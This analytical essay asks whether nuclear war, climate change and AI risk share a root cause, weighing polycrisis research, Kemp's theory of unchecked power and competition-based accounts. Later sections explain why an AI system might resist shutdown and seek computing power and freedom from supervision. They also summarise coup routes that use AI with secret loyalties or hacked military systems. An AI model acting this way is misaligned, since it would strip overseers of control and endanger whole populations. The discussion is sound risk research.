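Writing about polycrisis sometimes also suggests a single origin. *Critical responses to global systemic risk in an era of polycrisis* traces entangled crises to the "Great Acceleration", the rapid growth of industry and technology after the Second World War. But the Great Acceleration is mostly a name for a period in which many things increased together, and they need not have had the same cause. It also came too late to explain nuclear weapons, which the United States built during the war.

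### Applying the idea to the three risks

None of the three catastrophes is a polycrisis under the 2024 definition, because none has happened. Climate change comes nearest, since it already harms people through heat and extreme weather. Nuclear war and an AI takeover are only possibilities. The institute's 2022 definition covered interacting risks, so the three together might have qualified under it, provided that they do interact and could cause an irreversible collapse. We can't infer anything about their causes from whether they meet either definition.

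The stresses are more informative. In their 2025 report, Lawrence and colleagues list 14 that affect the whole world. All three risks appear in the list, but not all in the same role.

| Stress | Global systems it strains | Where the catastrophe comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Climate heating | Climate, ecology, health, economy, food, infrastructure | Extreme warming is a worse form of the same stress |
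| Geopolitical transition, as American dominance ends | World order, governance, economy, climate | Nuclear war is a possible result |
| Spread of artificial intelligence | Infrastructure, economy, world order, governance, energy, food | An AI catastrophe, sudden or gradual, is a possible result |

The most wide-ranging of the 14 stresses on the list affect six of the report's nine systems. This is only weak evidence that the authors don't see a single root cause, because they were not looking for a cause behind the stresses. One fault could in principle produce all 14.

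Geopolitical transition is the best candidate in the list for a cause that all three risks share. According to the report, rivalry between the great powers creates a significant risk of nuclear war, obstructs cooperation on climate change, and has turned AI development into an arms race, which makes caution harder to maintain. This rivalry is a common stress in the full sense, and anyone who denies that the three risks share any cause has to explain why this rivalry is not one.

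But rivalry between governments is not a root cause, because removing it would not greatly reduce all three risks. Global emissions rose through the 1990s and 2000s, when the United States had no serious rival. Calmer relations between governments would help with climate change, but people would still burn fuel to heat their homes and drive to work. The polycrisis framework allows for a partial cause like this, which contributes a lot to one risk and less to another.

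Another possible root cause is the tight connections between global systems, which Lawrence and his co-authors think are central to the present polycrisis. These connections strongly affect how harm spreads. After a nuclear war, people in countries that depend on imported food would starve when trade stopped. But the connections did not cause countries to build warheads, and the superpowers could have fought a nuclear war in the 1960s, when the world economy was far less integrated. For all three risks, global interconnection is mainly a vulnerability, not the reason the hazards exist.

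### What researchers have measured

Links between crises are easy to draw on a map but hard to verify. The World Economic Forum has published maps of connected risks since 2007, based on surveys of business leaders and other experts about which risks they think go together. Lawrence and colleagues object that these maps show only the correlations people perceive at one moment. A line between war and the cost of living could mean that war raises prices, that high prices lead to war, or only that both have been in the news. The maps also leave out cases where one risk makes another less likely.

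Survey answers also seem to reflect recent news. Only four of the top ten risks in the Forum's 2023 report were still in the top ten a year later, and slow-moving dangers can hardly have changed that much in that time.

The Cascade Institute's own list has this problem too. Lawrence and his co-authors drew up their 14 stresses from existing risk reports, several of which rely on the same kind of expert opinion. They then counted how many systems each stress affects, which they acknowledge measures how widely a stress reaches and not how severe it is. The economy is under strain from 12 of the 14 stresses and energy from only four, but that does not mean the economy is three times as fragile. The report does offer indicators for tracking each stress over time, which later research could use.

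Researchers have also combined databases of disasters, conflicts, financial crises and other shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019 to count how often different kinds struck the same country in the same year. Such overlaps became more common until about 2000, then declined in most regions and levelled off in the Middle East and Africa.

This is evidence against the view that crises have been accumulating ever faster, but it doesn't refute it. Part of the rise before 2000 may be due to better record-keeping. The counts also ignore severity, so a flood that affects a few hundred people counts as much as one that affects millions. And the data end just before the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, the crises that made the word "polycrisis" popular.

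The pairs don't establish causes. Floods and terrorist attacks are among the most frequent pairs, probably because both are common. If a country had a flood in half of all years and a terrorist attack in half, and the two were unrelated, a quarter of years would still have both. The counts aren't adjusted for this. Even if a pair occurred clearly more often than chance would predict, that wouldn't show whether one shock led to the other or a common stress caused both. Yearly figures also often can't show which shock came first.

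Researchers cannot yet separate causes from correlations across the whole network, but they do better with single links. We have good reason to think that the war in Ukraine raised food prices, because we can follow what happened to ports, shipments and contracts. Claims depend more on judgement as they move from links like that towards loops that run through ideology and migration.

### Objections

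Some critics dismiss "polycrisis" as a buzzword. The Conversation's *Polycrisis may be a buzzword* admits that such a label may prove empty, but defends the word for drawing attention to how crises worsen one another. Homer-Dixon and his colleagues reply that the idea can motivate research into how crises interact. That research is worthwhile, although people could do it under any name. By 2025 there was enough of it for Mark, Holder and colleagues to review the term's definitions and applications in *Understanding polycrisis*, so the criticism fits the speeches at Davos better than it fits the researchers' work.

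In *So we're in a polycrisis. Is that even a thing?*, Kluth argues that humanity's problems have always been linked, and that we have merely noticed how little we understand them. He advises people to pick a crisis they know something about and work on solving it. James (2024) also thinks such moments are not new, and adds that they tend to produce useful innovations.

Defenders of the concept accept that there have been earlier polycrises, but reply that the world is now far more connected. They point out that the value of world trade in goods rose twelvefold between 1980 and 2022. That figure is in current prices, so part of the increase is inflation, but the real growth was still large. This growth doesn't show that more trade means worse crises, because trade can spread shocks between countries but also brings grain to places where the harvest has failed.

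Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply, and similar fears returned in the 1970s. In *So You're Worried About a Polycrisis*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner thinks some of the talk of polycrisis repeats these fears in fancier language. He is right about where the idea came from, as Tooze himself calls Morin "a classic 1970s environmental alarmist". But the description fits the current research poorly, because half of the 14 stresses concern finance, inequality, politics and technology, and the one about population is as much about ageing and shrinking workforces as about growing numbers of young people.

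Drezner also suspects that the harmful feedbacks may not exist. This is the more serious complaint, and to answer it defenders need evidence of the feedbacks themselves, not a better list of stresses. So far they have little such evidence.

The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that crises that are only weakly connected can behave like a varied set of investments, in which a gain in one place often offsets a loss in another. High oil prices, for example, hurt consumers but discourage burning oil. Smith adds that the world has many buffers. When the supply of something falls, its price rises and people use less of it or find a substitute, which limits the harm.

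Suppose the harm from each of two problems varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The standard deviation of the total harm is then √(2 + 2ρ), which is 2 if the harms are perfectly correlated, about 1.4 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if ρ is −0.5. Unless the harms are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation of the total is less than the sum of the two separate standard deviations.

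This objection is strong for ordinary crises, and a map that shows only harmful connections does not account for it. Lawrence and his co-authors allow that one crisis can dampen another, but they worry about crises that worsen each other until the safeguards fail. Smith's comparison does not hold for catastrophes, though. An investor can make up for one bad year with another investment, but no amount of good news elsewhere would make up for a nuclear war that killed billions of people. Buffers also have limits, since rising prices can ration food after one poor harvest but not after several years without summers.

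A last group of critics complains that the word makes crises sound like natural events. Ang (2026), in *The world order after 2025*, writes that the term fails to capture our role in creating the situation or finding a way out of it. Cant (2025), in *The mirage of polycrisis*, objects from the left that it offers a mass of facts instead of an explanation based on social structure.

Tooze has come to share part of this worry. In *Polycrisis revisited*, published in September 2025, he wrote that "polycrisis" no longer seemed so apt as a general description of the world. He thinks the word suggests blind, anonymous forces, when much of the current danger comes from particular people with their own plans and interests. "Netanyahu is not a pandemic," he writes. But he doesn't want to explain everything by individuals either. If we say that Donald Trump did something, we still have to ask what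 money, connections and following allowed him to do it.

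## Power-seeking by small groups as the common driver

Luke Kemp, who studies global catastrophic risk at the Cambridge research centre CSER, argues that all three risks share one cause. CSER quotes the thesis of his 2021 BBC essay, that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". His 2025 book *Goliath's Curse* ties this idea to the collapse of ancient states. In a 2025 Mongabay interview, *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality*, he says that arms races are technically quite easy to solve and that "the problem is power".

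### The argument

Kemp's case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A few large organisations produce the hazards. He names the fossil fuel industry, big tech, and military-industrial complexes, meaning armed forces and the firms that supply them.
2. These organisations pursue profit, power and status.
3. Their hierarchies promote domineering people, and holding power then makes people worse.
4. Secrecy and weak oversight let them keep the gains and pass the risk to everyone else.
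5. Therefore unchecked power is the source of all three risks.

"It is not about human nature," Kemp told the Guardian in August 2025 (*‘Self-termination is most likely’*). He blames power-seeking by small groups. This explanation has an advantage over human nature because some societies concentrate power much more than others, which could explain why the danger varies.

The argument draws on a theory of how such organisations arose. A dominance hierarchy is a ranking that people enforce with violence, such as master over slave. Kemp calls a society built from several of these a Goliath, after the biblical giant, because it is large, violent and surprisingly fragile. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he names three conditions that help Goliaths form: wealth that is easy to see, steal and store; a small group that can monopolise the best weapons, as early rulers did with bronze;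 and a population that finds it hard to leave.

His best evidence is a comparison of Egypt and New Guinea. People in both places were farming by about 5000 BC, but only Egypt formed a state, ruled by pharaohs. Egyptians grew grain, which keeps for years, while New Guineans grew bananas, yams and taro, which are much harder to hoard. When the sweet potato reached New Guinea in the 17th century, the population boomed, but no state formed. The two places differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that farming and a large population aren't enough to produce a state.

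Kemp finds the same conditions in the modern world. In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer lists the equivalents: fossil fuels and data correspond to grain, warheads and drones to bronze swords, and borders and mass surveillance to the desert around the Nile. Data is the weakest match, because copying someone's data does not leave them hungry, as taking their grain could.

### Who produces the hazards

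The first premise fits nuclear weapons best. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated the world's arsenals as follows for January 2025:

| Country | Warheads | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,459 | 44.6% |
| United States | 5,177 | 42.3% |
| China | 600 | 4.9% |
| France | 290 | 2.4% |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 1.8% |
| India | 180 | 1.5% |
| Pakistan | 170 | 1.4% |
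| Israel | 90 | 0.7% |
| North Korea | 50 | 0.4% |

Control is even more concentrated than ownership, because an American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The danger is not quite proportional to the number of warheads, though. India and Pakistan have fewer than 3% of them, but a war between the two could cause famine around the world.

Whether a small group drives climate change depends on how we assign emissions. The Carbon Majors database, run by the research group InfluenceMap, traces them to the companies that extract the fuel. It attributes half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2023 to 36 companies. Many of the largest, such as Saudi Aramco and Coal India, are state-owned. But roughly nine-tenths of the emissions in such counts come from customers burning the fuel. The economist Lucas Chancel instead assigns emissions to people according to what they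 buy and own, and finds that the richest tenth of humanity causes about half. That is some 800 million people, too many to call a small group.

AI risk falls somewhere between nuclear war and climate change in how much it depends on small groups. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can afford to train the most capable models. But many developers release models that anyone can download, so control over a model may not last. And if humans lose influence gradually, as thousands of firms and governments hand over decisions to AI, those organizations will share responsibility with the firms that built the models.

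A terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen, which seems to contradict the first premise. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson replied to a similar worry in a 2020 model of biological risk. An attacker has to succeed at a series of steps, from having the idea to spreading the disease, and resources help at each one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are five steps, and a government has a 90% chance at each while a small group has 30%. The government succeeds 59% of the time and the group 0.24%, so it would take 243 such groups to match one government that tried. AI could weaken this argument by making the steps easier for small groups.

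The cause of a harm may be widespread even where production is concentrated. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, but nobody thinks people fly because of those companies' desire for power. Large organisations do most things in modern economies, including making vaccines and solar panels. Kemp therefore needs his other premises to show that these organisations create danger that society would not otherwise have chosen.

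### Who rises to the top

Psychologists use the term "dark triad" for psychopathy (a callous lack of empathy), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and narcissism. Kemp thinks people with these traits compete hardest for status and so end up in charge. In the podcast he says psychopaths make up about 1% of the population and 3–25% of people in places like boardrooms and parliaments, though he warns the studies are murky.

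That range is wide. Psychopaths would have to be about three times as likely as other people to reach a boardroom to make up 3% of it, and 33 times as likely to make up 25%. Even on the highest estimate, three-quarters of the boardroom are not psychopaths. Kemp has a second mechanism for them, citing experiments in which people who were given authority, or asked to remember having it, showed less empathy.

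David Althaus and Tobias Baumann make a narrower claim in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They argue that dictators with dark-triad and sadistic traits, such as Hitler and Stalin, did some of the worst things in history, and that researchers should look for ways to detect such people and keep them from power. This would do a lot to prevent a deliberate nuclear attack, since one person can order it, and would also help prevent someone from using AI to seize a country. It would do much less about a false alarm, an AI system that escapes its developers by accident, or the emissions from heating homes.

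Kemp extends the diagnosis from people to organisations. He asks us to picture ExxonMobil, the United States or Russia as a person who is boastful, distrusts the neighbours, always buys weapons, and gives less than 1% of their wealth to those in need. He admits that nobody can give a corporation a personality test. A company may also behave callously even if nobody in it is callous, because its managers answer to shareholders and would lose their jobs if they put the climate ahead of profit. In that case, replacing the managers with kinder people would change little.

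Kemp also cites laboratory games. Players who share a resource usually don't ruin it if they can talk to each other, although economists once expected that they would. When one player divides $100 and the other can refuse the deal, people tend to reject offers below about $30, even though refusing leaves them with nothing. The players most likely to betray others are those with dark-triad traits and those trained in economics or finance. Kemp infers that hierarchies, rather than people in general, get caught in arms races. But players trained in economics may betray others because they expect to be betrayed, and a government can expect the same of its rivals without seeking to dominate anyone.

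Cooperation among the powerful is better evidence for Kemp's view. Oil companies compete for customers but lobby together against climate policy. Kemp also says that the Israeli firm NSO Group sold its phone-hacking software, with official approval, to governments hostile to Israel. People who wanted profit and influence might do that, but people who cared only about beating their rivals would not.

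Kemp's theory still has trouble explaining where power-seeking groups come from. A column on the news site Scoop calls blaming a few groups "denial and distancing", since power-hungry elites keep emerging from the rest of humanity. Kemp partly concedes this in the podcast, where he names the desire for status as a root cause and says that everyone has it to some degree. The economist Paul Seabright, in *Messy versus Tidy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), also finds it odd that violent oppressors built states all over the world if humans are as averse to violence as Kemp claims. Kemp can answer that a small violent minority is enough once it controls the grain and the swords. But then power is an intermediate cause, and something in human psychology lies behind it.

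### Secrecy and passing on the risk

Officials kept the first nuclear weapons secret from almost everyone they would affect. Harry Truman did not learn the details of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, until he became president in April 1945. In Britain, a handful of ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Parliament did not hear of it for more than a year.

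Exxon's scientists modelled global warming in the 1970s and 1980s while the company publicly cast doubt on it. This probably delayed action. But secrecy can't explain most of the warming. The science was public by 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, and more than half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels has entered the air since then.

AI developers are unusual in warning the public about their own products, but they may hide how those products behave. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. If the staff knew of the breach, the delay supports Kemp's argument, because Australians were exposed to a risk that only the company could see. If the staff took a long time to notice it, the problem was ignorance. The Hugging Face attack looks more like ignorance, since OpenAI noticed it only after the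 victim did. Both failures leave the public unprotected, but requiring companies to disclose what they know would fix only concealment.

A project can be worthwhile for its owner even when its expected damage exceeds its gain, because other people bear most of the risk. Suppose an AI project would earn its owner $100 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, ten times the gain. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion and the project looks worthwhile to it.

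A commuter can make the same calculation on a tiny scale. She gets the full benefit of driving to work and bears almost none of the warming she causes. People can therefore pass risk to others without having power over them, which weakens the premise for climate change. The premise is also weak for nuclear war, because a leader who starts one will probably lose his own capital.

### The evidence from ancient states

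Kemp supports his account with a dataset called Moros (Mortality of States), described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024). Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, including Kemp, used it in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) to ask whether states become more likely to end as they get older.

The team studied 324 premodern states. Resilience, a website about sustainability, reports that the team counted an organisation as a state if it enforced rules over a territory and its population, and that the data run from 2000 BC to AD 1800. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) gives the span as five millennia.

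The team borrowed a method called survival analysis from research on human ageing. Suppose 100 states reach the age of 50 and five end within a decade, while 40 states reach the age of 200 and four end within a decade. Fewer old states ended, but the risk doubled from 5% to 10%. In the real data, the risk rose for about the first 200 years and then levelled off, whereas the risk of death in humans keeps doubling every six or seven years.

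The average risk rose with age. If states had differed only in how sturdy they were, it would have declined, because the weak ones would have fallen first. It therefore seems that either something wore many states down or their surroundings grew more dangerous over the same period. The levelling off is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the wear stopped or that only sturdy states were left.

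The study does not show that concentrated power caused this wearing down. It presents the 200-year pattern as a reason to look for mechanisms. Kemp thinks the mechanism is inequality and supports this with case studies. At Çatalhöyük, a settlement in Turkey that was strikingly equal for about 1,000 years, a standard measure of inequality doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later the site was empty. He says that by the end of the Roman Empire, the top 1.5% of people took about a third of output. The Irish Times review of *Goliath's Curse* reports that Kemp treats inequality as the weakness that eventually brings down every Goliath.

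Wismayer writes that signs of rising inequality preceded decline in almost every case. But settlements that grow rich usually grow unequal too, so we would expect this pattern even if inequality were harmless. To tell whether inequality contributed to decline, we would need to know how many states that were just as unequal survived the same droughts and invasions. In a 2026 review of *Goliath's Curse* in Peace Magazine, Stephen Harold Riggins thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm that inequality does.

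Even if Kemp is right about the ancient world, his explanation concerns vulnerability more than hazards. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, says that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers. Rome's rulers may have left it less able to survive a drought that they did not cause. The claim about nuclear weapons, emissions and AI is that powerful groups create the hazards themselves, and Moros contains no data on that.

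Even a theory that perfectly predicted the Soviet Union's collapse would have been little help in predicting what would happen to the nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was a heavily armed hierarchy that collapsed after about 70 years, but no nuclear war followed, and nuclear arsenals shrank enormously.

Past collapses also had different consequences. Kemp argues that many people were better off once an oppressive state had gone, which nobody expects of a nuclear winter. In the University of Exeter's announcement of the study, Marten Scheffer says we can't expect modern societies to be immune to the mechanisms that brought down earlier ones. That is a reasonable warning about how badly we might cope with a catastrophe, but it doesn't support a numerical estimate such as Kemp's 20–50% chance of global collapse before 2100.

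### Consumers, fear and voters

One objection is that people want cheap energy, and oil companies supply it. When France raised fuel taxes in 2018, crowds in yellow vests blocked the roads until the government cancelled the next increase. Kemp can reply that companies helped create this dependence by hiding their research and lobbying against alternatives, and he is right that demand isn't fixed. But people in poor countries would want electricity and transport even if no oil company had lied, and for most of the past century fossil fuels were the cheapest way to provide both.

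Another objection is that governments build nuclear weapons because they are afraid. Pakistan began its programme after losing a war to India in 1971, and sped it up when India tested a nuclear device three years later. Kemp's reply draws on what he calls the authoritarian impulse, which makes frightened people more willing to obey a strongman. A ruler who wants power therefore has a reason to keep them frightened. That happens, but Pakistan had reason to be afraid, and a modest and accountable government would have been afraid too. Fear may even explain the hierarchies. Ancient states that taxed lightly could afford fewer soldiers, which made them easier to conquer. If that is why domineering states won out, competition between states is the deeper cause.

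Voters have also backed nuclear weapons. Britain's first decision to build them was secret, but the Labour Party lost badly when it campaigned on giving them up in 1983, partly for other reasons. In a 2022 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 71% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Kemp could reply that voters depend on what governments and arms companies tell them, but he would then have to show that better-informed voters would choose differently.

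### The Trinity jury

Kemp tries to show this with a thought experiment. In July 1945 American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Germany had already surrendered, and some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. Kemp imagines that 100 Americans chosen by lottery had decided whether to go ahead. He told Wismayer that they would "almost certainly" have said no.

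The answer depends heavily on what the jurors hear. If they heard only that the test might end all life, they would surely refuse. But Kemp wants juries to hear from experts, and by July 1945 the physicists had calculated that igniting the atmosphere was all but impossible. The jurors would also have known that the war with Japan was continuing and that an invasion might kill a great many American soldiers. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% of Americans approved of dropping the bombs on Japanese cities.

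Later experiments suggest this was not just wartime feeling. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About one in five preferred a nuclear strike when conventional weapons would work equally well, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked survey respondents to imagine a war in which the United States could either invade Iran, at a cost of 20,000 American soldiers' lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Even when the bomb would kill 2 million civilians, nearly half of the respondents preferred it, and about 60% said they would approve if the president used it. If 60% of the public holds a view, a majority of 100 randomly chosen people will share it about 97% of the time. Choosing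 jurors by lottery would therefore rarely change the outcome on its own, so Kemp's argument depends on discussion changing the jurors' minds.

A Trinity jury might have decided differently from people answering a survey, who don't spend days with witnesses and know that nobody will die because of their answer. Approving of a bomb that would save soldiers is also different from approving a test with even a tiny chance of ending the world. The surveys don't show that the jury would have said yes, but they make it very hard to defend the claim that it would "almost certainly" have said no.

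Kemp's other imagined jury is more convincing. He asks whether randomly chosen citizens would have let Exxon bury its climate research in the 1980s, and it is hard to see why they would. In 2017 a real citizens' assembly in Ireland heard from climate experts, and 80% of its members said they were willing to pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities. Ordinary people may be more cautious than their leaders about climate change but not about nuclear weapons. That fits poorly with a theory in which the same gap between rulers and the ruled produces both dangers.

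### When power reduces risk

Powerful institutions have also made the world safer. In 1974 the French government announced a huge nuclear power programme with almost no public debate, and within about 15 years it produced most of the country's electricity with very low emissions. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who each commanded tens of thousands of warheads, agreed in 1987 to abolish a whole class of missiles. Kemp acknowledges achievements such as the eradication of smallpox, but credits unions and other popular movements with spreading the benefits of growth. His thesis is also about unchecked power, and Reagan's power was checked, since his treaty needed the Senate's consent. The French programme is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because the lack of checks probably helped it go faster.

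Another test is whether the danger rises and falls with the concentration of power. Kemp says that wealth inequality has grown since the 1980s, but nuclear arsenals have shrunk since then. The concentration of political power matches the changes in arsenals better. The deepest cuts came as communist governments fell and democracy spread, and China has been enlarging its arsenal at a time when, by Kemp's count, 45 countries are becoming more autocratic and only 18 more democratic. These parallel trends are weak evidence, but they suggest that Kemp should put more weight on political control than on wealth.

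Unchecked power does better than human nature on the four tests for a root cause. It plays some part in all three risks, is specific enough to tell us what to change, and explains things that the nearer causes don't, such as why Exxon's research stayed hidden. But removing it would not greatly reduce all three risks, which is the remaining test. Tighter control over leaders and companies could do a lot about reckless AI development and deliberate nuclear attack. It would do less about false alarms, and much of the demand for fossil fuels would remain. Unchecked power is therefore a common cause of the three risks, but not their root cause.

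### Power-seeking by AI systems

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI use "power-seeking" in a different sense. They argue that an AI system would seek power as a means to almost any goal. A system told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if its own survival isn't a goal in itself.

Suppose, for example, that a system must choose between two doors. The first leads to one outcome, and the second lets the system reach any of three others. If we know nothing about the system's goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best serves it, so there is a 75% chance that the system should take the second door. With 99 outcomes behind the second door, the chance is 99%. Money, computing power and freedom from supervision are like the second door because they keep more outcomes available than being switched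 off does.

The example assumes that goals are random and that the system plans perfectly. Real AI systems do not plan perfectly, and their goals are not random, because developers train them towards particular kinds of behaviour. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about very capable systems with badly chosen goals, but not a prediction about every AI.

Kemp's mechanism does not explain how an AI system could come to seek power. The system has no desire for status or dark-triad personality, and it did not grow up in one of the societies Kemp calls Goliaths. Kind and honest people at a worker-owned laboratory could build a power-seeking AI by mistake, while a tyrant could own an AI that always obeys him. Although people and AI systems can both be called "power-seeking", a remedy for one may not work on the other. A citizens' jury at an AI company might restrain its executives, but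 it would not change the goals of a system that the company had already trained badly.

Executives who want to get ahead may release a system before anyone has tested it properly, making an accidental takeover more likely. In that case human ambition is one cause of the danger from AI, along with the technical difficulty of controlling the system's goals.

### Using AI to seize power

The two kinds of power-seeking are closest when people use AI to take over a country. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why AI could make this easier. Until now, anyone with a large plan has needed many people to carry it out, and those people can refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and a dictator needs soldiers who will obey him. If AI systems did the work instead, a small group would no longer need to persuade anyone.

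The article describes three ways to stage a coup with military AI. A government might train the systems to obey its leader rather than the law. A company might build in a secret loyalty, so that the systems behave normally until whoever they secretly serve needs them. Or a country with much better AI might hack into the systems that another country's army depends on. Nobody has done any of this, and the article says that such scenarios may sound far-fetched. It adds that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup because other forces chose not to intervene.

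Kemp similarly fears a "Silicon Goliath", in which a small elite uses surveillance data to watch everyone and killer robots to enforce its rules. His theory fits this scenario much better than it fits emissions, because the people involved would be few, would be seeking power over others, and would depend on secrecy. Courts, legislatures and outside inspectors who could examine the systems would directly reduce the danger.

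A human or an AI could exploit the same technical weakness. If inspectors can't detect a loyalty that an executive has hidden in a system, they probably can't detect a goal that the system acquired by accident. Better inspection methods would therefore help against both. Other measures might reduce one risk but increase the other. For example, spreading advanced AI among many companies would make it harder for one group to dominate, but more people could then lose control of a dangerous system.

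## Competition between states and firms as the common driver

If an AI company replaced a reckless chief executive with a cautious one, she would still face competition. If she slowed down to test her models, investors and engineers might leave, and a less careful company would then set the pace. According to the structural version of the one-cause thesis, the danger comes from situations like hers, which give even well-meaning people strong reasons to do dangerous things.

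### The argument

The structural version has four premises and a conclusion:

1. States and firms compete, and no authority can make all of them keep an agreement.
2. Some dangerous choices, such as building a weapon, burning cheap coal or skipping a safety test, give an advantage to whoever makes them.
3. Competitors who refuse lose ground until they give in or someone replaces them.
4. Technology keeps increasing the harm that these choices can do.
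5. Therefore competition will end in catastrophe whatever the competitors want, and nuclear war, climate change and AI risk are three examples.

Kemp's theory needs domineering leaders, but this one doesn't. It could therefore explain why the same dangers persist when better people take charge.

### Selection

Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. They can all live in peace if they all choose it. But if one wants to expand, it may destroy one neighbour, absorb another, and drive a third into land nobody else wants. A fourth may defend itself successfully, but only by copying the aggressor's weapons and organisation. In each case the aggressor's way of life spreads, so "no one is free to choose peace".

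Schmookler borrows the idea of selection from Darwin. He argues that over thousands of years, societies that were good at winning power replaced societies that were not, though a weak society may survive beside a strong one for centuries. He doesn't claim that most people want power.

Selection through competition explains the ancient world better than the modern one. Since 1945, conquest has rarely eliminated a state. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has survived, partly because it has powerful allies. Selection also requires some competitors to survive, so they can't learn through it to avoid a catastrophe that would strike all of them at once.

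The entrepreneur Kristian Rönn, who wrote *The Darwinian Trap*, makes this last problem central. In Clearer Thinking's interview *Darwinian Demons* (2025), he defines a Darwinian demon as a selection pressure to behave in ways that harm others. A predator can become so good at hunting that it eats all its prey and then starves, because natural selection favours whatever works in the next generation, regardless of later effects. Rönn adds "Darwinian angels", which are pressures towards cooperation, like those that turned single cells into multicellular bodies. Including both makes his account more realistic than Schmookler's, but it also predicts less, since we need to know in advance which pressures will be stronger.

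Rönn applies the idea to AI. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the danger of AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war, but none signed that year's open letter calling for a pause. He thinks a company that paused would lose money and talented staff, and that each leader also comes to believe that the good guys ought to win. Kemp could equally attribute the missing signatures to ambition. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to see what the same leaders did when they had no serious competitors.

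### Traps without an aggressor

Schmookler's parable depends on one aggressive tribe, but Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* extends the argument to cases with no aggressor. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* retells his example of a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month without pollution, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm installs one, each makes $700. But a farmer who disconnects his filter makes $999, while the others drop to $699. When the others notice, they disconnect theirs too, and every farm's profit returns to zero.

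Alexander uses "Moloch", an ancient god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for whatever produces results that nobody wants. His many examples include arms races and cut-throat markets.

Nintil replies that one-off dilemmas of this kind are rare. People usually deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward cooperation and punish cheating, and they care at least a little about one another. Rival companies sometimes merge instead of ruining themselves, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did in 2000. This is a good answer for fish farmers, who could watch each other's filters, but it depends on the rivals having to deal with each other again. If one country believes it can win a nuclear war outright, or one company expects a decisive lead in AI, the threat of later punishment is a much weaker deterrent.

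### Generator functions and the metacrisis

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about the future of civilisation, makes the most sweeping claim, a metacrisis argument. According to Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, every catastrophic risk that humans create is a symptom of two "generator functions", patterns that keep producing new dangers. The first is win-lose rivalry combined with technology that is rapidly becoming more powerful. The second is that the things we build, which can't repair themselves, use up the living systems that can. Schmachtenberger argues that a civilisation that leaves these patterns in place will "inexorably self-terminate".

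Schmachtenberger explains the first pattern in *Transcript of Episode 7* of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. The strongest lion is at most about twice as strong as an ordinary one, and gazelles get faster as lions do, so lions don't wipe out their prey. Technology ended this balance. Fishing fleets can improve their nets far faster than fish can evolve, and a president with nuclear weapons can kill billions of times as many people as an ordinary citizen. Schmachtenberger infers that preventing any one disaster would gain us little time before another threatened.

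This argument explains why new dangers might keep replacing old ones, as a root cause should. But there are two generator functions, and only the first is about competition. Another page from Civilization Emerging gives more examples, including broken feedback loops and short-term decisions about long-term problems, and attributes only "almost" all the risks to them. Each addition weakens the claim that the risks have a single source. Schmachtenberger traces both functions to a deeper problem, that science has taught us how to cause things but we have no equally good theory of what to choose, though this is hardly more specific than blaming "bad decisions".

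### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white, for useful inventions, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or something about as bad.

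The default condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Self-interest is common, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

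Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His main contribution to this debate is to distinguish four kinds of vulnerability. In the first, destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people could cause it. In the second, a handful of powerful actors have reasons to do something devastating, such as launching a nuclear first strike. In the third, huge numbers of people each have a reason to do a little damage, as would be the case with global warming if it were much worse than we expect. In the fourth, an invention has a hidden danger, and even perfectly coordinated people would go ahead with it by mistake.

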